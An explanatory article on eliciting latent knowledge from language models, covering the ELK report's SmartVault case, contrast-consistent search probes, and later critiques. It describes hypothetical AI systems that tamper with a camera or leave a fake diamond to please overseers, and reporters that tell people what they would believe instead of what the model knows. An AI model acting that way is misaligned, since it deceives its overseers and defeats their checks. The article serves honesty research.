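# From discovering latent knowledge without labels to weak-to-strong generalization

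## The problem of getting a model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a machine-learning model to report what it knows when the people asking cannot check the answer. Latent knowledge is information that a model has and uses internally but does not reliably report. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Two later papers, both with Collin Burns as first author, studied it experimentally. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to extract true answers from a model's internal activations without learning from any human answers, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on the flawed answers of weaker ones, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

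### How people train language models

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers have the network predict the next word across a huge body of mostly human-written text. A score called the loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower it. As the network turns input into output, each layer computes a long list of intermediate numbers called activations, or hidden states. If the network has computed something about a text that doesn't appear in its output, researchers can look for it in the activations.

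Facts about the world help prediction, so a network trained to predict well tends to learn them even though nobody asked it to. Gerlach's notice of a talk by Christiano, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gives a simple example. A model that predicts the next frame of a video may infer the positions and velocities of the objects in it, but it outputs only pixels.

A pretrained model continues text. To make it answer questions or follow instructions, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples. In the simplest case, each example has a label, which is the answer the trainer wants, such as "true" or "false" for a statement, and the loss measures how far the model's answer is from the label. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the labels with people's ratings of the model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behavior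 more likely.

Training a model to imitate human text and training it to please raters both depend on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. A model that imitates human text may learn common misconceptions. A model that learns to please raters may produce errors they can't detect, since an undetected error scores as well as a correct answer. Burns and colleagues argued in 2022 that making models bigger would probably not fix this, because the problem lies in what training rewards and not in what models can do. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Reviewers can't reliably judge whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, so their ratings measure how good the work looks.

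### The vault and its camera

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simplified hypothetical case called the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to predict those judgments. The system then searches many action sequences for one whose predicted footage scores well.

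A plan can score well by keeping the diamond safe, but also by replacing it with a fake or tampering with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. These plans all look the same on screen, so nothing in the search favors the ones that keep the diamond safe. The owner could install more cameras and have them watch one another, but Christiano and colleagues were not satisfied with that because it may fail once the plans become sophisticated enough, and it leaves the owner in an arms race with their own security system.

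Yet the predictor seems to have the missing information. If it correctly forecasts footage of a diamond because a thief is about to tamper with the camera, its computation must take the tampering into account somewhere. The proposed solution is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in plain language, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the reporter answers no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

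The authors don't formally define what it means for a predictor to "know" something. Their informal criteria are roughly that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that the model predicts better because it does. They also keep to what they call the narrow version of the problem. The Alignment Research Center, which offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed strategies, described the goal as honest answers to "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. This includes whether a diamond is in a room, but not whether some strange new arrangement of atoms counts as a strawberry.

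### Two reporters that fit the same labels

The obvious way to train a reporter is to label situations simple enough for people to be sure what happened, fine-tune on those labels, and hope that the reporter stays honest in harder situations. Christiano described this plan earlier in 2021, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, and the ELK report treats it as the baseline to improve on.

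To find out how it could fail, the authors suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables connected by probabilities. One variable might be whether a thief came in, another the voltage on some wire, and another what the camera shows. Anyone who observes some of the variables can infer likely values for the rest. The predictor's net may be far more detailed than the human's, and may describe the world with different variables.

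A direct translator is a reporter that answers from the model's own knowledge by converting the values the predictor has already inferred into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country.

A human simulator is a reporter that works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the action sequence, then reports that conclusion. It does not use the predictor's knowledge of where the diamond is.

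Let *t(x)* be the true answer in situation *x*, and *h(x)* the answer a person would give after seeing the footage and the actions. The trainers have picked only situations that people can understand, so *h(x)* = *t(x)* for every training example. If the predictor is also right about these situations, the translator outputs *t(x)* and the simulator outputs *h(x)*, so both match every label and have zero loss. The training loss therefore gives no basis for choosing between them. The two reporters differ only where *h(x)* ≠ *t(x)*, and the trainers left those situations out because they had no way to label them correctly.

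For the question "Is the diamond still in the room?", the possibilities look like this:

| Situation | Where the diamond is | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a clumsy thief | In the room | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | Gone | No | No | No |
| A labeler misses a visible sign of theft | Gone | Yes (a mistake) | No | Yes |
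| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Gone | No reliable label | No | Yes |

In the third row, labelers get a fraction *e* of the training examples wrong. The simulator reproduces their mistakes and keeps its perfect score, while the translator disagrees with the label on that fraction, so training now favors the simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside because they see many plausible ways to reduce labeling errors, and because a method that favored the translator on perfect data would probably tolerate a few errors. That tolerance could be small, though. In their illustration, if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, any error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable.

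Better data does not clearly help. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Training on these labels would rule out a reporter that imitates the onlookers, but not one that reasons as well as possible within the human understanding of the world and checks for every trick a human operator might have devised. Such a reporter would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack that exploits physics no human understands. AI assistants could widen human understanding, but people with assistants might need far more computation to learn what gradient descent has already put into the predictor.

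The authors also considered adding a penalty to the loss that would fall harder on the simulator than on the translator. Complexity seems a natural thing to penalize, since a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator only needs to map human concepts onto the predictor's. But the translation may become more complex as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning doesn't have to, so the translator could end up with the larger penalty. Another idea, closer to what Burns later tried, was to penalize answers that are inconsistent across different situations. But a bad reporter might learn to appear consistent too. The authors suspected that it always could, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth, though they called this argument far from watertight.

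### Honesty and truthfulness

The direct translator is honest, but it can still be wrong. Burns and colleagues (2023) used the standard distinction, in which a model is honest if it reports what it believes to be true, and truthful if what it reports is true. A model that repeats a false belief it picked up in pretraining is honest but not truthful. A human simulator describing a clumsy theft gives the right answer, but only because a person would too. The goal of ELK is honesty, and its practical value comes from cases where the model knows more than the questioner.

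Researchers with an answer key can score truthfulness directly, but to score honesty they need independent evidence of what the model believes. MASK, a 2025 benchmark by Ren and colleagues, gets this evidence from the model's own answers. As Anthropic's alignment researchers describe it in a 2026 post, the tester first asks a question in a neutral setting and treats the reply as the model's belief, then applies pressure and looks for a contradiction. In one scenario, the model must manage a family's public image and is asked whether a family member went to prison. The test catches a model that contradicts its first answer, but a human simulator would pass if it gave the same humanly plausible answer both times.

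### Worst case and average case

The vault argument shows that correct labels cannot guarantee a direct translator. It does not establish how often real training would produce a human simulator. How much that frequency matters depends on which version of the problem one wants to solve.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a training strategy that yields an honest reporter even in the worst case, however the model works internally. Their method is a game in which a "builder" proposes a strategy and a "breaker" describes a conceivable model on which it fails. If the failure is plausible, the builder must start again. The breaker can describe a network that reasons like a Bayes net, for example, because a network could work that way, whether or not real ones do. They feared that a method that works on human-level systems might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another.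 They also thought the worst case might be quicker to study, since they could test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution is possible.

An average-case version of the problem requires only a method that gets honest answers most of the time from the models people actually train. In his earlier post, Christiano reported that many machine-learning researchers who were optimistic about alignment expected something like this, with smart enough models generalizing to honest answers on their own. One argument for this is that the model already understands the situation, and the simplest way to answer may be to put that understanding into words. But a model whose main task already involves predicting people has most of a human simulator ready to reuse. Language models fit this description fairly well,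 since pretraining consists largely of predicting what people write. Christiano also wanted experiments on the question, and in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* he asked whether models trained to answer honestly where people can check would stay honest where they can't.

Burns's two papers both approach the problem experimentally. The 2022 paper explicitly contrasts ELK, which it describes as a worst-case theoretical problem, with its own empirical problem, on which current models allow progress. The two papers differ in how they deal with labels.

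In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a method that uses no human labels. A human simulator fits such labels well, and a method that never trains on them at least does not reward a model for matching them. Their method searches the model's activations for something with the properties that truth must have, whatever anyone believes about the answers.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues responded by accepting flawed labels and relying on generalization, meaning how a model behaves beyond the examples it learned from. They reasoned that a strong pretrained model should already represent the task well, so its supervisor only needs to draw out that knowledge. This works only if the strong model doesn't learn its supervisor's mistakes, even though its training rewards it for copying them.

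## 2022: finding true statements without labels

In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way of answering yes-no questions from a language model's activations without any labels. CCS trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input and leaves the model unchanged. People usually train probes on statements already labeled true or false. CCS instead uses the fact that a clear-cut statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. A feature of the activations that tracks truth should therefore give opposite readings for a statement and its negation, and Burns and colleagues expected few other features to do that.

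The questions can be about facts ("Are cats mammals?") or procedures ("Is 22+59=237?"), as long as they have a definite answer. The two possible answers can be any pair that exclude each other, such as "positive" and "negative" for the tone of a film review.

### How the method works

The researchers write out each question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair, with *x*⁺ standing for the "Yes" text and *x*⁻ for the "No" text. The researchers run the model on both and record its activations at the end of each text, usually from the last layer. One of the texts is true, but the method has no information about which.

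The activations also differ for a duller reason: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that detected only the last word would give opposite readings for every pair and reveal nothing about cats. To prevent this, CCS normalizes the two halves separately. For all the "Yes" texts together, it finds the mean *μ*⁺ and the standard deviation *s*⁺ (a measure of spread) of each number in the activations, and rescales:

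normalized activation of *x*⁺ = (activation of *x*⁺ − *μ*⁺) / *s*⁺

CCS then rescales the "No" texts with their own mean and spread. This removes what the "Yes" texts have in common on average, including much of the effect of the last word. Subtracting the means is important for CCS to work at all, but dividing by the spread matters less.

The probe turns each normalized activation, a list of numbers *φ*(*x*), into a probability that the text is true:

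*p*(*x*) = sigmoid(*θ* · *φ*(*x*) + *b*)

*θ* is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), maps any number *z* to a value between 0 and 1. *θ* is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it each text's activation lies.

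In an invented example of the steps, each activation is a single number, and the "Yes" texts average 3 and the "No" texts average −3. The example omits the division and uses *θ* = 1 and *b* = 0 to keep the arithmetic short.

| Text | Raw activation | After subtracting the mean | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.881 |
| Are cats mammals? No | −4.5 | −1.5 | 0.182 |
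| Is 22+59=237? Yes | 1.2 | −1.8 | 0.142 |
| Is 22+59=237? No | −1.4 | 1.6 | 0.832 |

In the raw column, every "Yes" text has a positive value and every "No" text has a negative one, so a probe could do well there by detecting the last word. After the subtraction, the sign depends on whether the text is true.

In practice nobody sets *θ* and *b* by hand. Training adjusts them to lower the sum of two terms, averaged over all the pairs:

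consistency loss = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of *p*(*x*⁺) and *p*(*x*⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the confidence loss pushes the smaller probability toward zero. The confidence loss would not be enough by itself either, because a probe could satisfy it by calling every text false. For the question about cats, the losses under different probes would be:

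| Probe's behavior | *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.881 | 0.182 | 0.004 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| Undecided about both texts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Calls both texts false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The example with the answers swapped | 0.182 | 0.881 | 0.004 | 0.033 | 0.037 |

Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times from different random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels. Since the two probabilities rarely add up to exactly 1, the probe's final answer averages the two estimates it has of "yes":

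*p*(yes) = ½ [*p*(*x*⁺) + (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]

For the cats this is ½ (0.881 + 0.818), or about 0.85, so the answer is yes. For the sum it is about 0.15, so the answer is no.

### Which side is true

The last row of the loss table shows that a probe that gets every answer backwards has the same loss as one that gets every answer right, because swapping the two probabilities changes neither term. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups, but it can't identify which group is true.

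Burns and colleagues described a way, in principle, to tell which group contains the true statements. Take two statements the probe has put in different groups, such as "cats are mammals" and "22+59=237". One must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The group that the "and" statement falls into is therefore the false group. This works only if the model can also evaluate the combined statements. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) later used such combinations to make CCS fully unsupervised.

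The original experiments did not use this fix. They scored each probe both ways against the correct answers and reported the higher accuracy, so a probe could never score below 50 percent on a test set. For coin flips on 400 balanced test questions, this would raise the expected score from 50 to about 52 percent. The increase would be larger for a probe that had found a feature unrelated to truth that happened to correlate negatively with it in one dataset. The evaluation therefore used a small amount of labeled information, one binary choice per test set, even though the training used none. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) still scored CCS this way when comparing it with a newer label-free method.

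### Accuracy on ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. The tasks included judging the tone of reviews, sorting news by topic, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, choosing the ending of a story and answering questions that need common sense. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), balanced between the two answers, and used 60 percent for training and 40 percent for testing. They phrased each task in about nine ways, because a model's accuracy can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

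"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which asks the model the question without worked examples and takes the answer it gives the higher probability. Because models often favor one answer whatever the question, a calibrated version shifts the cutoff until the predictions split evenly between the two answers. The paper used a supervised probe as a ceiling, trained on the correct labels with logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a linear classifier.

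One model, T0, had already trained on nine of the ten datasets, so the authors left it out of the averages. The accuracies for the other five, in percent, were:

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 60.1 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 76.8 | 62.8 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
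| Supervised probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.0 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

CCS beat calibrated zero-shot prompting by 4 points of accuracy on average. Most of this came from T5, where the gain was nearly 13 points. Without T5, the average gain was a little under 2 points, and on RoBERTa CCS did slightly worse than prompting. But CCS was less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts fell from 6.1 points to 3.2.

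The more surprising result may be that CCS scored well above 50 percent, since its training never indicated which answers were correct. It also transferred between tasks. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 percent across the datasets, about as good as training on each task separately. A probe that had only learned which label was more common in one dataset could not have done this. "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" concluded that models may represent something related to truth in a similar way across tasks.

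The logical rule may not explain CCS's accuracy. The same paper also tested a simpler method that subtracts one normalized activation in each pair from the other, finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and splits the examples at zero. This method has no consistency or confidence term, yet it averaged 70.1 percent accuracy. Burns later recalled that a version of this clustering method came first and that CCS came from attempts to improve it.

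Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS probes on a newer model, Llama-2-7b, using the full loss and each of its two terms alone. On film reviews, full CCS reached 87 percent accuracy, the confidence term alone reached 81, and the consistency term alone reached only 60. They think this is because consistency is easy to achieve along a direction where the activations hardly vary, since every probability there is close to 0.5. The confidence term moves the probe toward directions where the activations vary a lot, and the property that flips between the two texts of a contrast pair is often one of those directions. They also found that on some datasets the result depended on the random starting point. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, for example, accuracy averaged 71 percent with a standard deviation of 14 points across 30 starts.

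### Prompts meant to mislead the model

CCS was meant to recover a model's latent knowledge when its output is false. High accuracy on ordinary questions would not by itself distinguish CCS from asking the model, so Burns and colleagues tried to make models answer falsely. They began each prompt with seven questions and absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should then answer wrongly too, but its internal representation of the truth might stay intact.

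Most of the models were barely affected. Only UnifiedQA's accuracy dropped substantially, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent with calibrated zero-shot prompting. CCS's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. On its face, this is the hoped-for result, since the model's answers got worse while the probe's did not.

But opening questions with correct answers had a similar effect. The prefix may therefore have lowered accuracy because it was unlike the text the model was used to, and not because the model was imitating falsehoods. There was some evidence for imitation, since several of the absurd answers contained numbers and the model started giving high probability to numbers where it should have answered "positive" or "negative". But that looks more like confusion about the format than like a model stating something it represents as false.

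The result also depended on which of UnifiedQA's activations CCS used. The model has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. CCS remained accurate on the encoder's activations, but on the decoder's its accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent, nearly as large a drop as with prompting. This fits the idea that layers further from the output are less affected by what the model is about to write. It also means someone applying CCS to a misleading model would have to choose the right layers.

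A different experiment gives better evidence that CCS can find information missing from the output. DeBERTa was trained to fill in hidden words, so its outputs mean little when no word is hidden. The experiment used Amazon reviews with no hidden words, put the label in the middle of the prompt, and took both the output and the activations from the end. Zero-shot prompting adapted to this setup scored 71.6 percent, and CCS scored 93.7 percent.

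None of these models was trying to deceive anyone. "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" included no test for active lying, though it suggested agents that learn to lie in the board game Diplomacy as a future case. All ten datasets consisted of questions that people can answer, so we can't tell from accuracy whether the probe has found a feature for "this is true" or one for "a person would say this is true".

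### The case for doing without labels

Burns took up that problem in December 2022 in a companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*. He focused on how an experiment on existing models could provide evidence about models that know more than any human, and less on the accuracy of CCS.

His main example was a future language model that accurately predicts news articles from their dates, even for dates in the future. Such a model would have learned a great deal about the world that people don't know, and nobody had a way to extract it. The success of human feedback on current models is little evidence that it would work here, since that success depends on the models being no more capable than the people judging them.

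The CCS loss doesn't involve human judgment, so it doesn't have to change when a model passes human ability. Burns argued that success with a label-free method on human-level questions is therefore at least some evidence that it would work on harder ones. He didn't count reading a pretrained model's outputs as label-free, even though it requires no new labels, because those outputs are predictions of human text.

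He gave three reasons to expect the approach to work. First, neural networks tend to learn features that help with their task, and a feature that tracks whether text is true should help a model predict what comes next, because accurate text usually continues accurately. Second, networks often represent such features simply, as directions in their activations. Third, truth obeys logical rules that most other features don't, so those rules can help identify it.

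Burns acknowledged that the paper did not show that current models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that CCS can recover knowledge beyond human ability. He thought unreliability was the least serious problem, because further experiments could probably fix it. He worried more that a very capable model might know something without connecting it to language. For example, a superhuman Go program has knowledge about positions, but its activations need not represent any sentences about them.

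Burns answered with a thought experiment in which a prompt lists questions too hard for any human, along with the correct answers. A good enough predictor should detect that the answers are all correct and continue with more correct answers. To do that, it has to represent whether an answer is true, even when no human could tell. If it doesn't do so by default, Burns expected that changing the prompt or the training would be enough to make it.

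### Telling the model's belief from a human's

The remaining worry was that CCS might find some other internal feature that behaves logically like truth. Representing what a human would say helps a model predict human text, and that feature also gives opposite readings for a statement and its negation. A probe that found it would be a human simulator. Burns thought this would probably happen by default. He guessed that current language models represent roughly "what a human would say is true" and have no separate feature for what they themselves take to be true.

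His remedy was to find all the candidates and then choose between them. He expected a model to represent only a few truth-like features consistently. A model might benefit from tracking whether a statement is true and whether people would believe it, but it would rarely benefit from tracking whether Bill Gates in particular would believe it. After CCS found one such feature, researchers could rerun it to look for another that is uncorrelated with the first, and repeat this until no more turned up.

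If the model's own belief is on the resulting list, the researchers only need enough information to pick it out. Each bit of information halves the number of candidates. Burns usually imagined that one to three bits would be needed, enough to choose among two to eight candidates, and thought even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would be manageable.

When the list contains only the model's belief and "what a human would say", he distinguished them with an idea from the researcher Beth Barnes, which is to give the model questions that it can answer and humans can't. On these questions, the human feature should be close to 50/50, because a human would say "I don't know", while the belief feature should be confidently true or false. The confidence loss in CCS already favors the belief feature here, since a feature that is 0.5 for both texts in a pair incurs a loss of 0.25.

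A reader pointed out in the comments that people are often confident and wrong, especially when something has deceived them, as with the perfect fake in the vault. Burns replied that the researchers choose the test questions, so they can pick ones on which people have no opinion. They could identify the belief feature on those questions, then use it to read the model's belief about the vault. This answers the objection, provided that the same feature represents the model's belief in both cases. The researchers would also need to find questions that the model can answer, without being able to check its answers.

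The list might include worse impostors, such as "what a misaligned AI system would say". Burns suggested that a system has to keep track of its own lies to tell them, so its lies should be easier to predict from its own representations than from those of an honest system. He offered this only as a rough sketch and assumed throughout that the model does not try to hide its representations.

The plan depends most on the list being short, and another commenter gave a reason to doubt that. Suppose a model stores each of *d* unrelated facts in its own coordinate, with +1 for a statement of the fact, −1 for its negation and 0 everywhere else. Any direction *θ* whose entries are all +1 or −1 then gives each statement and its negation opposite readings, so it passes the consistency test. There are 2^*d* such directions. Ten facts already give 1,024, Burns's upper figure, and 300 give more than the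 number of atoms in the observable universe.

The commenter didn't think real models store facts this way, but suggested that they might group facts by who believes them, and that these groups could be combined in a similarly large number of ways. Someone else objected that a network with a limited number of weights can't compute so many features. That is true of features the network computes separately, but CCS accepts any direction with a low loss, even if the network doesn't use it. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS consistency conditions.

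### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, first author of the ELK report, replied in the comments on Burns's post. He agreed with much of it and especially liked studying methods that are unaffected by whether a model surpasses human ability. But he doubted that removing the labels was what mattered.

For Christiano, the core question was how simply a model represents truth. He argued that a label-free method works if the representation is simple enough for the search to find truth before anything else. A supervised method with a complexity penalty works under nearly the same condition, because it needs the honest answer to be simpler than the alternatives that fit the labels. If truth is a single direction in the activations, reporting it is much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the ELK report, so either method should find it. Both may fail if truth isn't represented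 simply.

He argued that using whatever labels people have could only make a method more likely to work. In his view, leaving them out is useful mainly as a check, because if a method performs well only with labels, one should probably assume that it has fitted them too closely.

He was also less worried than Burns about other truth-like features. He thought that if a linear probe can read off the truth, a procedure for calculating what would look true to people should be far more complex, and that stricter consistency checks could rule out the other features. He was more concerned that a model that understands things humans don't might not represent claims about them in a simple form. Human text anchors the representations of current language models, so he wanted to see the methods tried on systems without that anchor, such as networks that play Go. He still thought it more likely than not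 that reporting the truth is simpler than the alternatives, at least for some time after models pass human level.

Christiano read the experimental results more cautiously than Burns did. He wasn't surprised that CCS could compete with zero-shot prompting, since a model's activations would presumably contain a clean feature close to whatever it is about to output. He found CCS's margin over prompting more informative, and estimated that it covered about half the gap between zero-shot accuracy and the supervised probe. The paper's averages give a lower figure. CCS's 71.2 percent accuracy covers 40 percent of the distance from plain prompting (62.8 percent) to the probe (83.7 percent), and only 24 percent of the distance from calibrated prompting (67.2 percent).

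Even an exact figure for the gap between CCS and the supervised probe would be hard to interpret. If the supervised probe recovered the model's honest answers, then CCS missed a large share of the model's knowledge, which Christiano said would look like a negative result. But some of the gap may arise because a probe learns from labels what the task is, such as what counts as a positive review. The supervised probe is also linear, so its score does not show whether the model represents truth linearly.

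Burns agreed that avoiding labels was mostly useful for validation, and that the paper gave little evidence about how future models would represent truth on superhuman questions. He had been surprised that the feature could be found without labels, because he would have expected to need a supervised probe. He put the chance that his hypothesis about future models was true at 75 to 80 percent. Much of that confidence came from the possibility of changing the prompt or the training. He suspected that he and Christiano did not disagree much.

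They still disagreed about what label-free methods could become. Clustering may work only if truth has a simple representation, but Burns hoped to list enough properties of truth that only truth would satisfy them all, and he didn't think human oversight would help much with this. Such a search wouldn't have to use a linear probe. In preliminary experiments, he had replaced the linear probe in CCS with a small neural network, which performed about as well but less reliably. He suspected this was because current models represent one truth-like feature, the truth of "what a human would say", almost linearly.

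## 2023: doubts about the method and its author's move to OpenAI

During 2023, several researchers tested CCS and found it less specific to truth than Burns had hoped. That year Burns moved from Berkeley to OpenAI, where he led the work that became "Weak-to-Strong Generalization". His papers and talks from the period don't confirm that the criticism made him change methods, and the dates rule out part of that explanation.

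### Twenty probes with similar accuracy

In March 2023, Roger reran CCS on two of the original models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He kept only the datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90 percent accuracy, so the information was present for CCS to find.

One of Roger's results favored CCS. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as a separate probe for each, which fits the original finding that probes transfer between tasks.

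Roger also tried untrained probes with random directions, which averaged 75 percent accuracy on some easy datasets. A random direction can do that well only if the activations for true and false texts differ so much that many directions partly separate them. CCS still did better. In a reply to the post, one of the method's creators pointed out that going from 75 to 95 percent cuts the errors to a fifth, but agreed that later work should compare CCS with random probes rather than coin flips.

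Roger then ran a search similar to the repeated one Burns had proposed for finding the model's own belief, using an idea from the researcher Nora Belrose. After each run, he required the next probe to use a direction at right angles to all the previous ones. He did this 20 times, and average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, ruling out the first direction lowered it from 92 to 91 percent. Combinations of these directions often worked too. Roger therefore estimated that picking out the right one would take at least 20 bits of information, enough to choose among about a million candidates, whereas Burns had thought ten bits would be manageable.

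But probes with different directions can detect the same feature. Suppose the activation of every true text is (1, 1, …, 1) and that of every false text is (−1, −1, …, −1). A probe that uses only the first number classifies every text correctly, and so does one that uses only the second. Their directions are at right angles, but the probes always agree, so there is no need to choose between them. The reply from the CCS side suggested that something like this explained Roger's result.

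Another of Roger's findings seemed to support this view. He took the difference between the average true and average false activations and removed that direction from the data. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes then fell to about 50 percent. CCS's defender took this as a sign that the model had only one truth-like feature. Another commenter used invented data to show that the same thing can happen when two independent features each predict the answer, because removing the difference leaves the true and false groups with the same average. Roger compared the probes' accuracy, not their answers to individual questions, so his test could not settle whether they had found one feature or many.

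He also checked whether the probes' outputs followed the logical rule on questions they hadn't been trained on. A probe that outputs 0.4 for every text has a CCS loss of 0.4² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.20. On test questions, trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than that. They often gave both texts in a pair a probability near 1, or both a probability near 0. Accuracy stayed high because the final answer combines the two probabilities, and the more extreme one was usually correct. A chart in the original paper had shown much cleaner probabilities, but it used training data, and the paper's authors agreed to say so in a revised version.

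CCS's defender replied that the method is meant to sort statements correctly, and that because it needs no labels, researchers can always include the questions they care about in the training data. This is a reasonable defense of the accuracy figures, but it gives less support to the original argument that a feature represents truth if it obeys the rules of logic.

On GPT-J, the results also depended on what came after the answer. When Roger added "That's right!" to the end of each text, CCS sometimes became much less accurate on the last layer's activations. Supervised probes did not, so the activations still contained the information. Using activations from eight layers earlier made CCS more robust.

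### How much the loss contributes

In May 2023, Scott Emmons argued that most of the method's performance comes from the contrast pairs rather than the CCS loss. In the original paper's results, standard unsupervised methods applied to the same pairs were 97 to 98 percent as accurate as CCS, as Farquhar and colleagues noted in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*.

Some algebra helps explain why the simpler clustering method, which picks the direction where the differences within pairs vary most, does so well. Let *u* be the reading of a "Yes" text along some direction, and *v* the reading of the matching "No" text. Normalization gives both an average of zero, so:

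variance of (*u* − *v*) = average of *u*² + average of *v*² − 2 × average of *uv*

The first two terms are large when the readings are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term raises the total when *u* and *v* have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. In the earlier cat example, the normalized readings were 2.0 and −1.5. The square of their difference is 12.25, of which 6.25 comes from the first two terms and 6 from the last. A direction with high variance therefore tends to have the properties that the CCS loss rewards.

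Emmons's finding shows that ordinary statistics can exploit consistency once someone has built the pairs, not that consistency is irrelevant. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and the simpler method also tend to give the same answers. Two unrelated methods that are each 80 percent accurate would agree on 68 percent of questions. In every case the researchers checked, CCS and the simpler method agreed more often than this kind of calculation predicts.

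This was a problem for Burns's longer-term plan to list enough properties of truth that only truth would satisfy them all. CCS's loss included one such property, but including it had added little accuracy. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry and colleagues (2023) proposed a different loss that produced nearly the same probe as CCS at one setting, and they found tentative evidence that another setting gave a more accurate one. Schouten and Bloem later replaced the training with an eigenproblem, a standard matrix calculation that gives the solution directly, and got similar performance.

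### Probes that learned someone else's opinion

Roger's twenty probes may all have found the same feature. Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, looked for cases where CCS finds the wrong feature.

They began with a proof that any yes-no property of a question can satisfy the CCS loss. For example, a probe could track whether the question has an even number of letters. "Are cats mammals?" has 14, so the probe would give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text a probability of 0. For a question with an odd number of letters, it would give 0 and 1. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is exactly zero even though the probe has learned nothing about whether cats are mammals.

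A further proof shows that one can take any probe, choose any set of questions and reverse the probe's answers to those questions without changing the loss. This proof uses a corrected version of the loss, because the original slightly favors low probabilities. (That is also why the best constant guess is 0.4 and not 0.5.)

These proofs cover every conceivable probe. A real CCS probe is linear and can use only what is in the model's activations, which may have no direction for the number of letters in a question. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that the loss doesn't determine what the probe learns. That depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, and nobody had an argument that these would favor truth.

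They tested what probes learn in practice on three language models, the largest of which was Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights. They trained each type of probe from 50 random starting points. In one experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt about a film review. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at judging the reviews, and many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

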